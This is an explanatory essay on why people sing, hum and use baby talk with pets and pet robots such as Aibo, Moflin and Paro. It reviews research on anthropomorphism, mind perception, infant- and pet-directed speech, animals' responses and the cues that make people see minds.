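# Singing to pet robots and animals: anthropomorphism, attachment and what they show about other minds

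## What is going on when someone sings to a pet robot or an animal?

Many people sing, hum and talk in a baby voice to their pets, and some do the same to robots built to look and move like animals. Suppose a woman hums to her dog at bedtime while, in the flat next door, a man hums to a small furry robot he has just put on its charger. The two tunes may sound much alike, and both people might say that their listener enjoys the humming.

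In everyday talk about someone singing to a dog or a robot, people fail to separate four things. The first is what the person does, such as humming, stroking the listener and saying "good night". The second is what the person feels, which may be tenderness or only relief that the day is over. The third is what the person believes about the listener, for instance that it is tired and that the tune calms it. The fourth is whether the dog or the robot feels anything at all during the humming.

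Any of these can occur without the others. The man may hum out of habit and believe nothing in particular about the robot. The woman may be sure that her dog is content even though it has a sore tooth. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (Banino, 2026) mentions that owners of robot vacuum cleaners have named them, decorated them and mourned them when they broke, but that doesn't show that those owners thought the vacuum cleaners had been happy.

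People often reason in two steps from the singing to the listener's mind. First, they infer that a man who hums to his robot as he would to a creature that could enjoy it must think the robot feels. Then they infer that because he lives with the robot and thinks it feels, it probably does. Each step needs its own evidence. Psychologists can test the first by comparing what people do with what they say when asked directly. The second depends on whether people's impressions of other minds are accurate, which is harder to check. If either step fails, the argument fails, but a dog that someone sings to may still feel a great deal, and other evidence could show that it does.

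Very few researchers have directly studied singing to pets or pet robots. The nearest evidence is mostly about speech, and it may not carry over well, because humming to a dog doesn't put a mental state into words the way asking it "are you sleepy?" does.

### Pet robots and the people who keep them

A pet robot has an animal-like body and behaviour and is designed for people to keep and care for as a companion. The best known is Aibo, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. Sony sold more than 150,000 of the first series before dropping it in 2006, according to Gulf News' *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'*, and a new model in 2018 sold 20,000 in six months. In June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out but continue in the United States. It has never disclosed how many of the current model it has sold, according to The Straits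 Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). Paro, a white furry robot modelled on a baby seal, is found mostly in care homes and hospitals, where staff use it with people who have dementia. Lovot, from the Japanese company Groove X, rolls around the home on wheels and is warm to hold.

The clearest recent figures are for Moflin, a robot pet that Casio put on sale in November 2024. It is a ball of fur about the size of a guinea pig, with eyes but barely any legs, and it wriggles and squeaks when someone pats it. Mynavi News' *カシオ「Moflin」に癒やしカラー「さくら色」が登場 AIペットは“人”をつなぐ存在へ* (2026) gives sales of over 10,000 in the first seven months and 20,000 by December 2025, more than Casio had expected. The company had aimed at single women of about forty, but buyers ranged from their twenties to their fifties, still mostly women, and they took the robot out of the house more often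 than its developers had foreseen. Casio began selling it in the United States and Britain in October 2025 and, according to The Straits Times' *Casio's AI pet robot Moflin gets new pink colour*, in China in June 2026. A Tokyo hospital has used Moflins to keep children company on its wards since February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026).

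Other makers have followed. Mirumi, a fluffy robot from the Tokyo firm Yukai Engineering, clips to a bag and turns its head towards sounds. The first 3,000 in Japan sold out within a week of the launch in April 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Adorable, Approachable Androids?* (2026). Robot pets on sale in China include Ropet, Fuzozo and Huawei's Smart Hanhan. China Daily's *AI pet mkt cat's meow for the lonely* (2026) describes a Shanghai office worker whose robot cat greets her as "Mommy" when she comes home. Another, Wang Yimeng, whose landlord forbids animals, takes her Ropet on business trips and said "It won't die, get sick or shed."

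These sales are small compared with spending on live pets. Twenty thousand Moflins at the original Japanese price of 59,400 yen come to about 1.2 billion yen, or 7 million dollars. According to China Daily, spending on urban dogs and cats in China was about 46.6 billion dollars in 2025. Sales also overstate how many people keep using such a robot, since a buyer may put it away after a month. Nobody appears to have counted how many owners sing to theirs.

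Makers and journalists often describe pet robots as if the fourth matter above, the truth about the listener, were already settled. Casio, quoted by Nippon.com, calls Moflin a "smart companion with emotions like a living creature". Mynavi News states as fact that the robot has emotions of its own. The behaviour Nippon.com reports is more modest. Over about 50 days, Moflin's noises and mannerisms change to suit its owner. We can't tell from a product description whether anything inside the machine deserves to be called emotion, because that depends on how the machine works.

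### What "anthropomorphism" means

The owners, and perhaps the journalists, are doing what is usually called anthropomorphism. Here the word means attributing human traits, especially thoughts and feelings, to something that is not human, whether or not it has them.

The last clause of that definition matters because some scholars would leave it out. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, found that the field of human–robot interaction has no agreed meaning for the word, and that one camp regards anthropomorphism as a category mistake that people ought to avoid. But if anthropomorphism is an error by definition, and saying that a dog is frightened counts as anthropomorphism, then the statement is wrong before anyone has looked at the dog. This camp may well be right about robots, but it needs an argument based on what robots are like, not on the definition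 of a word.

Bhatti and Robert also distinguish several other things called anthropomorphism. Engineers often use the word for a feature of the design, whereas psychologists use it for something that happens in the user. Moflin's breathing movements, which Casio added to make it seem more alive, belong to the design; an owner who sees them and says "it's asleep" is making an attribution. Attributions can be mindless, meaning a quick reflex set off by a familiar cue, or mindful, meaning a considered inference from what the person knows about people. This distinction matters when we infer what people believe from how they act. Someone who says "poor thing" when a robot falls off a shelf may be reacting by reflex, and may not hold any belief that they would defend a minute later. Attributions can also change over time. Bhatti and Robert cite studies in which people found it tiring to keep treating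 a robot as humanlike, and drifted back to treating it as a machine.

Measuring anthropomorphism with a single score can also hide differences in what people believe. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had some of their 183 participants chat with a companion program for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They scored anthropomorphism by averaging 22 questionnaire items about the program's experience, agency, consciousness and general human likeness. That was enough for studying how the chats affected people's social lives, but it would not be enough here, because two people could get the same score when only one of them thought the program could feel anything.

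The narrower term "mind attribution" means taking something to have mental states, as shown by what a person says, judges or expects. Attributing a mind to a human baby is not anthropomorphism, and a person can anthropomorphise a car by seeing a face in its headlights without attributing a mind to it.

### Experience and agency

People judge minds on more than one dimension. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a short paper, is the most influential evidence for this. It reports a set of online surveys about 13 "characters", including adults, a five-month-old baby, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a frog, a chimpanzee, a family dog and a robot. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which of the two is more capable of feeling pain, using a five-point scale. Eighteen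 surveys covered mental capacities and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent would rather save from destruction. The analysis included 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

They then looked at which capacities went together. If people rank the same characters high for both hunger and fear, the two capacities correlate, and factor analysis, a statistical method, can replace them with one underlying dimension. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. The larger, which the researchers named Experience, accounted for 88 per cent and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. The smaller, Agency, accounted for 8 per cent and included self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. Experience is the capacity to feel, such that there is something it is like to be the creature or machine, and agency is the capacity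 to plan, choose and act. Theriault and Young (2014) illustrate the contrast with a robot, to which people may grant complex goals but little pain or fear, and a baby, to which they readily grant sensations while recognising how little it can plan.

Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that the baby scored high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse. Normal adults scored high on both. The dog scored closer to the baby than to the robot, with fairly high experience and modest agency. The robot scored very low on experience and middling on agency.

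The two dimensions also went with different moral judgments. Characters with more agency seemed more deserving of punishment if they caused a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), and characters with more experience seemed more painful to harm (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). These correlations are rough, since there were only 13 characters, but they suggest that it matters which kind of mind a person sees in a robot, because an owner who thinks it can plan cleverly might still have no qualms about switching it off.

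We can draw only limited conclusions from the survey about the man and his robot. The respondents had never met the characters they rated, and none of them rated a robot of their own. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* reproduces what they saw, which was a photograph and a sentence or two about each character. The dog was Charlie, a springer spaniel and "a beloved member of the Graham family". The robot was Kismet, a talking head with no fur that babbled and made faces. The scores are also relative, so a low score means that people ranked Kismet below the others for feeling, but they may have thought it felt a little or nothing at all. The item closest to experience in the philosophical sense, being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", was tied almost equally to both dimensions (0.71 and 0.69), while hunger was tied much more specifically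 to the Experience dimension.

### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the survey had asked people to compare characters, and so had revealed how people sort characters. People may rank a robot, a dog and an adult in much the same order for joy as for pain without thinking of joy and pain as the same sort of thing. In most of their four studies, each participant instead rated one entity on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6. The first study used a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about both. The last had 431 American adults and covered 21 entities, from a stapler to a grown human.

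Three groups of capacities emerged each time. The first concerned the body (hunger, pain, tiredness, fear), the second what the researchers called the heart (pride, guilt, embarrassment, telling right from wrong), and the third the mind (seeing, hearing, remembering, recognising someone, working towards a goal). Each group combined some form of experience with some form of agency. The body group, for instance, included having free will as well as getting hungry. Answers about the robot showed most clearly that these groups differ from a simple split between experience and agency. Participants were quite willing to say that it could see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences of a kind, but they denied that it had free will or a sense of right and wrong, which one would expect to fall under agency.

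Weisman and colleagues repeated the original survey with 248 people and got the same two dimensions, so they did not conclude that the earlier result was wrong. They suggest that people use one scheme for telling beings apart and another for thinking about what goes on inside a being. This seems plausible, but their participants were all in the United States, so the second scheme may be partly local.

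The finer scheme is probably more useful for someone who hums at bedtime. "It knows my voice" belongs with the mind items, and people fairly easily attribute that kind of ability to a robot. Tiredness, calm and feeling safe, which are the states a lullaby is for, all fell in the body group, along with hunger and pain.

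## Why do people use a lullaby voice with listeners who are not babies?

A person humming to a dog or a robot can sound like someone settling a baby. Adults speak and sing to babies in characteristic ways, and many people use some of the same features with animals. The features they use are a clue to why they do it, because some seem to depend on what the listener can do and others on how the speaker feels.

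### Lullabies and baby talk

Corbeil, Trehub and Peretz (2013), in *Speech vs. singing*, describe lullabies as slow and low in pitch, with melodies that tend to fall, little variation in loudness and a soothing tone of voice. Play songs, which parents use to amuse a baby or get its attention, are usually faster, higher and louder, and vary more in pitch. The tune and words only partly determine which type a song is. According to *Early social communication through music* (Nguyen, Flaten and colleagues, 2023), a parent can sing the same song either way, and the lullaby version tends to sound quieter and more airy.

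The two styles can differ less in pitch than this suggests. In *The reciprocal relationship between maternal infant-directed singing and infant gaze* (Reisner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 74 mothers sang a well-known German lullaby and a well-known play song to their seven-month-old babies. They sang the lullaby more quietly and more slowly, at an average of 136 beats a minute against 163, but the average pitch of both songs was 250 hertz, a little below middle C. The tempo difference was partly due to the metronome the experimenters played before each song, at 100 beats a minute for the lullaby and 170 for the play song. Still, the babies looked at their mothers more often and for longer during the play song, as one would expect.

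Adults speak to babies more slowly and repetitively than to each other, and in a higher, more varied pitch. The best evidence that people all over the world change their voices for babies comes from *Acoustic regularities in infant-directed speech and song across cultures* (Hilton, Moser and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 1,615 recordings from 410 people in 21 societies, ranging from the city of Beijing to a group of 35 Hadza hunter-gatherers in East Africa. They asked each person to speak and sing as if to soothe a fussy baby, then to speak to an adult and sing a song that was not for babies. They trained a computer program on recordings from 20 of the societies and tested whether it could tell, from sound alone, which recordings from the remaining society were for babies, repeating this for each society. Given one recording for a baby and one not, the program would pick out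 the one for the baby 91 per cent of the time for speech and 82 per cent for song, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

When people spoke to a fussy baby, their pitch was higher and more varied than when they spoke to adults, and their vowels were more distinct. When they sang to the baby, their pitch stayed about where it was in their songs for adults, but they sang more softly and in a smoother voice. Hilton and colleagues suggest that speech distracts a fussy baby by catching its attention, whereas song calms it. They also think their recordings may understate how distinctive singing to babies is, since some people chose love songs and ballads for the adult version. Customs also vary, and the Mbendjele of Central Africa, for example, sing to their babies but rarely use baby talk.

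In a second experiment, 51,065 people from 187 countries listened to the recordings online and guessed whether each was for a baby or an adult. They did better than chance, though only slightly for songs. They also tended to answer "baby" when they heard singing, whoever it was for. So a neighbour who hears the man humming may think of a baby just because he is humming.

Babies relax when they hear lullabies, even ones from societies whose music they have never heard. Bainbridge, Bertolo and colleagues (2020), in *Infants relax in response to unfamiliar foreign lullabies*, showed 144 American babies videos of animated characters singing foreign songs, eight of them lullabies and the others matched songs for dancing, healing or expressing love. Heart rate, pupil size and the electrical activity of the skin all indicated that the babies were more relaxed during the lullabies. This held throughout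 the first year of life, so the babies had probably not learned it from hearing music at home. When the researchers asked parents which songs they would use to calm their own baby, the parents almost always picked the lullaby, according to Harvard Gazette's *Frère Jacques, are you sleeping?* (2020).

Research on speech to animals has mostly been about the bright, high voice of "who's a good boy?", which is closer to a play song than to a lullaby. Corbeil and colleagues played 50 babies recordings of a woman speaking cheerful nonsense syllables in a similar voice and of the same woman humming a lullaby, and the babies listened longer to the syllables. Studies of speech to pets are therefore probably better evidence of how people get an animal's attention than of how they hum it to sleep.

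### How people speak to pets

Researchers usually compare the voices people use with babies, pets and adults on pitch, warmth and the clarity of the vowels. To measure warmth, they filter the recordings until the words are hard to make out and ask other people to rate the emotion that remains. Vowel clarity takes some arithmetic. What makes one vowel sound different from another is mainly two resonances of the mouth and throat, known as the first and second formants, or F1 and F2. If we plot "ah", "ee" and "oo" on a graph with F1 on one axis and F2 on the other, they form a triangle. Lovčević, Benders and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Exaggeration of Vowels in Infant-Directed Speech*, give its area as:

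½ × | F1(ah) × [F2(ee) − F2(oo)] + F1(ee) × [F2(oo) − F2(ah)] + F1(oo) × [F2(ah) − F2(ee)] |

The larger the triangle, the easier it is to tell the vowels apart. Phoneticians call this exaggeration hyperarticulation. Journalists often call it stretching the vowels, though a speaker can hold a vowel for a long time without making it more distinct.

Denis Burnham and colleagues (2002) were the first to apply these measures to pets. *Baby talk goes to the dogs, and cats* (Bower, 2002) describes how they recorded 12 Australian mothers at home, talking to their six-month-old babies, to their dog or cat and to another adult. The mothers had a toy sheep, shoe and shark to talk about, so that all three vowels would come up often. The mothers raised their pitch and put more emotion into their voices for both babies and pets, but exaggerated their vowels only for the babies. Burnham's explanation,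 in HealthDay's *Differences Found Between Baby and Pet Chatter* (2002), was that people are "very good at picking up the linguistic, social and emotional needs of our audience". Babies get the clear vowels because, unlike pets, they are going to learn to talk.

If speakers fit their vowels to what the listener might learn to say, they should use clearer vowels with a parrot than with a dog, because parrots can at least imitate words. Xu, Burnham and colleagues (2013) recorded 11 adults for *Vowel hyperarticulation in parrot-, dog- and infant- directed speech*. Later researchers disagree about how well the result supports this prediction. Lovčević and colleagues list parrots among the listeners for whom people exaggerate their vowels, while *Positive valence contributes to hyperarticulation in maternal speech to infants and puppies* describes only a trend in that direction. With 11 speakers,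 the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

People who talk to babies may differ from people who talk to dogs, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Gergely, Faragó and colleagues (2017), in *Differential effects of speech situations on mothers’ and fathers’ infant-directed and dog-directed speech*, avoided this problem by recording Hungarian parents who had both a child under 30 months and a dog. The parents told a story, solved a task and taught something to each listener, and also spoke some fixed sentences. Both fathers and mothers exaggerated their vowels for the child but not for the dog. When they chose their own words, they used a higher pitch with the dog than with the child. This difference disappeared with the fixed sentences, where parents of the younger children used a higher pitch with the child. At least in Hungary, the high voice people use with dogs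 is evidently more than a weaker version of the one they use with babies. Recordings of people reading a script may also misrepresent how they talk at home.

The contrast in vowels is less secure. In *Positive valence contributes to hyperarticulation in maternal speech to infants and puppies*, ten American mothers talked to their six-month-old baby, to a puppy from an animal shelter and to an adult. Their vowel triangles for the puppy were nearly as large as those for the baby. The difference between puppy and adult just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it was large, at about one standard deviation. Students rated the positive emotion in the mothers' speech on a scale from −4 to +4, and the average was 0.98 for puppies, 0.91 for babies and −0.37 for adults. Burnham's mothers had sounded less warm with their pets than with their babies, and many of those pets were presumably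 full-grown. People's vowels may change when they feel tender or cheerful, and a puppy may bring this out more than a full-grown pet does.

The way mothers produce clear vowels also gives reason to doubt that mothers are always trying to teach when they use them. In *The origins of babytalk*, Kalashnikova, Carignan and Burnham (2017) measured the movements of mothers' tongues and lips as well as the sound of their speech. The mothers' vowels were more exaggerated with their babies, but their tongue and lip movements did not explain the difference. The mothers were raising the larynx, which shortens the vocal tract and makes a speaker sound smaller. The researchers suggest that mothers may do this unconsciously to seem less threatening. Not all parents exaggerate their vowels, either. Lovčević and colleagues pooled 35 studies and found a moderate exaggeration for babies overall (0.41 to 0.69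 standard deviations, depending on the analysis), but Norwegian and Cantonese speakers have shown the opposite.

People adjust their voices to the listener, but probably not by working out what it can understand. They raise their pitch and sound warm with both babies and pets. How clearly they pronounce vowels seems to depend more on the listener, though it is still unclear whether this is due to the listener's ability to learn words or the speaker's affection for it. Pitch also varies with the occasion. Gergely and colleagues cite recordings of women whose pitch rose when they greeted their dogs after an absence and was low when they were about to leave. Saying good night to a dog may be more like leaving it than greeting it, which would bring the voice closer to a lullaby, but nobody seems to have recorded owners at bedtime.

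### Speaking to a picture

People can use this voice without the intended listener present. Ben-Aderet and colleagues (2017) recorded people reading a greeting aloud, with phrases such as "Hello cutie!", while looking at photographs of dogs. The readers raised and varied their pitch for dogs of every age, and used the highest pitch for puppies. In Hilton and colleagues' recordings, about one participant in ten had no baby available and imagined one instead. The woman who hummed lullabies for Corbeil and colleagues looked at pictures of babies to get into the right mood.

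None of these people thought that a photograph could hear them. They could use the voice because something reminded them of a baby or a dog, or because they had imagined one. This makes the voice weaker evidence of what people believe about the listener, since a man who coos at a furry robot may be responding to its big eyes and small body in the same way. But it doesn't show that pictures alone prompt the voice, because the experimenters had asked for it, and few people coo at a photograph outside an experiment.

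Humming may have even less to do with the listener. Nguyen and colleagues cite reports that singing improves parents' mood and reduces their anxiety. They also cite the suggestion that lullabies help parents manage their own emotions as well as the baby's. Corbeil and colleagues point out that adults find lullabies soothing too, that people sometimes use them as laments or when caring for the dying, and that humming may be the most common kind of singing people do alone. If so, some people who hum to a dog or a robot are humming mainly for themselves, with the dog or robot as company. That would explain why the habit could persist when the listener never responds, though researchers have tested these effects with parents and babies, not with pets.

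### How dogs and cats respond

Animals may encourage the voice by reacting to it. Ben-Aderet and colleagues played their recordings to dogs through a loudspeaker with no person near it, and combined measures of how much each dog attended to the loudspeaker and approached it. Puppies reacted more to dog-directed speech than to ordinary speech, while adult dogs reacted about equally to both. Taken alone, these results would suggest that adult dogs do not benefit when owners use the voice with them.

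Two other experiments suggest that adult dogs do notice the pet-directed voice. Jeannin, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Pet-directed speech draws adult dogs’ attention more efficiently than Adult-directed speech*, filmed 44 adult dogs and 19 puppies as a loudspeaker played the same phrase in different voices. The adult dogs looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the phrase was in the pet-directed voice, and the higher its pitch, the longer they looked. This may conflict with the earlier result because the studies used different measures, since a dog can look at a loudspeaker without walking over to it.

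Benjamin and Slocombe (2018), in *‘Who’s a good boy?!’*, tried to make the situation more natural by having people in the room and using the kind of speech owners use. Adult dogs were more attentive and friendlier to a person who had talked in a dog-directed voice about things that concern dogs than to one who had talked as if to an adult human. A second experiment swapped the voices, pairing the dog-related words with a flat voice and the adult conversation with a bright one, and the preference disappeared. The dogs seem to have needed the words and the tone together, which makes it hard to apply the result to humming, since it has no words.

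Dogs can recognise words even when the speaker's tone is neutral. *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) recognise meaningful content in monotonous streams of read speech* (2025) describes a test in which owners read aloud in a neutral voice and included the dog's name followed by "come on then". As the title indicates, dogs could pick out the phrase. A dog that looks up when its owner sings may have heard its name in the song.

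Charlotte de Mouzon and colleagues in France (2022) played recordings of speech to 16 indoor cats. The cats reacted when their owner switched from the voice people use with adults to the one they use with cats, but took little notice when a stranger made the same switch. This suggests that the cats had learned what usually follows when their owner uses that voice, perhaps food or stroking. A baby who relaxes to a lullaby in Hopi is doing something different, because it has not learned what follows that song.

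These experiments measured whether animals looked, came closer or otherwise reacted. A lullaby is supposed to make the listener react less, so the results are weak evidence about whether humming soothes a dog. The animal's response also can't be the only reason people use the voice, because they use it with old dogs as well as puppies, and even with photographs of them.

### How often people do it at home

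Most of the recordings so far come from laboratories or arranged sessions. *Cross-species conversations* (Jonkoski, Lorig and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of ordinary life, helped by the fact that participants didn't know when they were being recorded. It uses recordings from four American studies in which people carried a device that switched itself on for short periods through the day. The participants were older people, meditators, couples coping with breast cancer and people who had recently divorced or separated, and none of the studies was about pets. Across the four studies, 240 people had a dog or cat with them in 5,072 clips, each 30 or 50 seconds long. Coders marked 30 features of each clip, using a scheme called AURAL-Pet.

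On average, people spoke to the pet in 63.3 per cent of the clips in which one was present, and used the pet-directed voice in 27.1 per cent. Women used it slightly more than men (28.6 against 24.0 per cent), but individuals ranged from never to always. The most common sign was a higher or more varied pitch, heard in 21.4 per cent of clips. The coders also heard altered vowels in 17.6 per cent. This need not contradict Burnham's result, because the coders judged by ear and counted vowels that were merely drawn out, whereas Burnham measured how distinct the vowels were.

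The coders also marked "mind reading", in which someone says aloud what the pet might be feeling, thinking or wanting. It occurred in 8.6 per cent of clips, even under a definition broad enough to include "you want to go potty?". People used the special voice about three times as often, so roughly two-thirds or more of its use came without a spoken guess about the animal's mind. Owners may believe a good deal about their pets that they don't say in a given half-minute, but their words often provide no evidence that they are thinking about the animal's feelings when they use the voice.

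None of the 30 features is singing. "Non-word sounds" count as talking to the pet as an animal, so a coder might have put a hummed tune there, but the published percentages don't separate humming from other non-word sounds. The researchers were not looking for songs and had already cut their list from 55 features to keep the coders from tiring. Counting the singing in the same clips would give the first decent estimate of how often people sing to their pets.

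For now, the only figures on singing come from surveys, often run by companies that sell things to pet owners, and they are weak evidence. People who answer a survey about their pets are likely to be fonder of them than the average owner, and a yes-or-no question counts someone who once sang "Happy Birthday" to a cat the same as someone who hums to a dog every night. Jonkoski and colleagues chose recordings over questionnaires because people forget what they said or prefer an answer that makes them look good, and both problems apply to singing as well. A survey can show that singing to pets is not rare, but not how often it happens, what it sounds like or whether the singer thinks the animal enjoys it.

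### Speaking and singing to robots

There is even less evidence on pet robots. The most useful recordings are of 51 German schoolchildren, aged 10 to 13, who gave spoken instructions to an Aibo. Engineers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg made them to study how computers might recognise emotion in speech. A hidden operator controlled the Aibo and sometimes made it disobey, but the children thought it was responding to their orders. Five listeners labelled each of the children's words, and one of the labels was "motherese", an older name for baby talk. At least three of the five chose that label for about 1,260 of the 48,401 words, or 2.6 per cent.

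This is a small share, but the children were trying to steer a robot along a route, a task that gives little reason for tenderness. Their use of the voice shows that people don't need a living listener or experience as a parent to use it. It is harder to say what the children thought about Aibo, because the listeners labelled how the words sounded. When Aibo finally turns left, a child might say "good dog" sweetly without believing that the robot is pleased.

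Evidence from vowels is also harder to interpret when a robot takes spoken orders. Lovčević and colleagues note that people exaggerate their vowels when they talk to computers, foreigners and people who are hard of hearing. They do this to make themselves understood. So if a man speaks to his robot in a high voice with very clear vowels, he may be raising his pitch out of affection and exaggerating his vowels because he suspects the speech recognition is poor. Researchers who study the voices people use with robots would need to measure warmth separately.

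Robots may also encourage people by responding. In the experiment by Reisner and colleagues, the mothers' singing became more varied just before and just after the baby looked at them, so the singing seems to have drawn the baby's attention and then adapted to it. *Positive valence contributes to hyperarticulation in maternal speech to infants and puppies* cites an experiment in which mothers stopped exaggerating their vowels when their babies couldn't hear them. A robot such as Mirumi, which turns its head towards sounds, gives its owner some of the same feedback. This might lead people to talk or sing to it longer than they would to a stuffed toy, but that is a guess until someone compares the same robot with its responses switched on and off.

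If people sing lullabies to machines, they are most likely to sing them to robots modelled on babies. Two Japanese examples, Babyloid and HIRO, are meant for older people to hold and look after. HIRO has no face, but plays a recorded baby's voice that can change from crying to laughing when someone cuddles it. People who hold such a robot may well rock it or talk to it. That is close to lulling, but it doesn't show how often they sing, because someone can rock a robot without singing.

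## What makes a person see a mind in a robot or an animal?

People can use the lullaby voice with a photograph, so the voice alone is poor evidence that they see a mind in the listener. But people do see minds in animals, and sometimes in machines, and psychologists have been studying why since the 1940s. Whether someone sees a mind depends partly on how the animal or machine moves, looks and responds, and partly on the observer. Two people can watch the same robot, and only one of them may think it is shy.

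### Movement

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students, all women, to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The others described living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. In a common version, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

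The shapes had no faces, so the students had to judge them mostly by their movement, and they largely agreed. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 27 described the disc as frightened, timid or dependent. Heider and Simmel traced some of these judgments to particular movements. The two smaller shapes seemed to belong together because they arrived, moved around and left together. The small triangle seemed to lose the fight because it moved backwards and ended up motionless against a wall while the large one kept hitting it. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, though the questions invited this by asking what kind of person each shape was. Their stories varied much more, including one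 in which the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him.

Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard shapes a little between exposures, and their outline includes a fight and a chase. The students may therefore have been following roughly the plot its makers had planned, as people do with any cartoon. But people don't see minds in every moving shape. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality* describes a later test with 12 short clips of two triangles. In some clips the triangles bounce around without interacting, and in others they move in step or seem to respond to each other. Findings from this test indicate that viewers' use of words for intentions depends on how the triangles move.

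Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, reviewed experiments on which movements make a shape look alive. One of the strongest cues is that the shape starts moving without anything pushing it. Even newborn babies distinguish shapes that do this from shapes that don't, if they can see the movement begin. Sudden changes of speed or direction also make a shape look alive, and so does heading for a goal. People are very good at spotting one shape chasing another among many moving shapes, but participants missed chases in which the pursuer strayed more than about 30 degrees from a direct path to its target. The impression therefore depends on whether the movement fits a pattern that people pick up easily.

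According to Parovel, these impressions are fast and hard to resist, and they persist even when people know they are looking at dots on a screen. A robot vacuum cleaner meets several of the conditions, since it sets off by itself, changes direction abruptly and heads for its charger. This may be partly why people name them. But seeing something as alive, or as trying to get somewhere, is closer to attributing agency than experience. Some of Heider and Simmel's students mentioned rage and fear, but a person can write that a triangle is furious without thinking it feels anything.

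### Baby-like faces and eyes

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, proposed that certain features of infants trigger the urge to care for them. He called these features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. According to *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, they include a head that is large for the body, large eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and a soft surface. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* points out that he arrived at the schema by looking at pictures, without measuring anything.

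Later researchers measured and altered these features. Glocker and colleagues (2009) edited photographs of babies' faces to change the width of the face, the length of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth. They asked people how cute each baby was and how much they wanted to look after it. Such experiments have generally supported Lorenz, since people find faces with stronger baby features cuter. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) made similar changes to pictures of humans, dogs and cats, which they showed to children aged three to six. The baby schema affected how cute the children thought the faces were and where the children looked.

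People may judge the cuteness of babies and animals in much the same way. In the experiments for *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, looking at puppies' faces changed how cute people then found babies' faces. *That brachycephalic look*, a 2023 paper on dogs with short muzzles, cites early studies in which more infantile proportions made even cartoons of inanimate things seem cuter. A designer can therefore give a robot the same appeal without making it look human. Paro, for example, looks like a furry baby seal.

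It is less clear that cuteness leads people to think something has a mind. According to *In the mind of the beholder*, adults judge cuter babies to have better social skills and cognitive abilities. *Kindchenschema and cuteness elicit interest* mentions the theory that cuteness prompts people to think about the mental states of whatever they find cute, and to play with it as well as protect it. But these findings are about human children, who have minds regardless of how they look. For now, the baby schema better explains why someone wants to pick up a Moflin than why they might think it is lonely. To show that cuteness also leads people to see minds in robots, researchers would have to test whether people attribute more feeling to a robot when it has bigger eyes and a rounder head.

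Owners of baby-faced dogs sometimes talk about them as people. In interviews for *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog* (2026), one owner described his French bulldog as "a family person", paused, and corrected himself to "a family dog". The correction suggests the first phrase was more a habit of speech than a considered opinion. Cuteness may also depend partly on how people treat a thing. The experiments in *Beyond the baby schema* (2026) found that people judge objects to be cute when they see someone touching them, so a robot might look cuter because its owner is stroking it.

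Eyes may affect whether people see a mind in a robot more directly than the rest of the baby schema does. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, expect people to treat two round shapes on the front of a robot's head as eyes and to take their movements as deliberate looking. They cite research in which people attributed feelings, an understanding of other minds and a sense of right and wrong to robots from facial features alone. Arms, legs and hands mattered more for judgments about how a robot could act on the world. If this is right, a face makes people more likely to attribute experience to a robot, whereas self-propelled movement mainly suggests agency.

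A robot's face doesn't determine which feeling people will see in it. Phillips and de Visser note that if a robot with eyes backs away from someone, that person might think it is frightened or that it is politely making room. A robot designer might think neither, knowing that the eyes are there to make people comfortable and that the robot may not see with them.

### Responses to what a person does

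Small differences in timing can change what people think caused a movement. In experiments that Parovel describes, one square moves towards another and touches it, and then the second square moves off. People see the first square push the second, but the impression disappears if the second square starts moving more than about 140 milliseconds after it is touched. If the second square starts before the first one reaches it, and moves much faster, people say that it saw the other coming and ran away, or even that it was afraid.

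Those squares responded to each other, whereas a pet robot responds to its owner. That may be a stronger cue, though the squares aren't evidence of that. In *Human–dog relationships as a working framework for exploring human–robot attachment*, Krueger, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) describe how Sony modelled Aibo on the behaviour of dogs. Aibo answers to its name, distinguishes an affectionate pat from a sharp stroke and becomes less likely to repeat what it was doing when struck. It also has expressive eyes on small screens. When Aibo looks up at the sound of its name, its owner sees a face, a movement and a well-timed response at once, and can't easily tell which makes it seem attentive.

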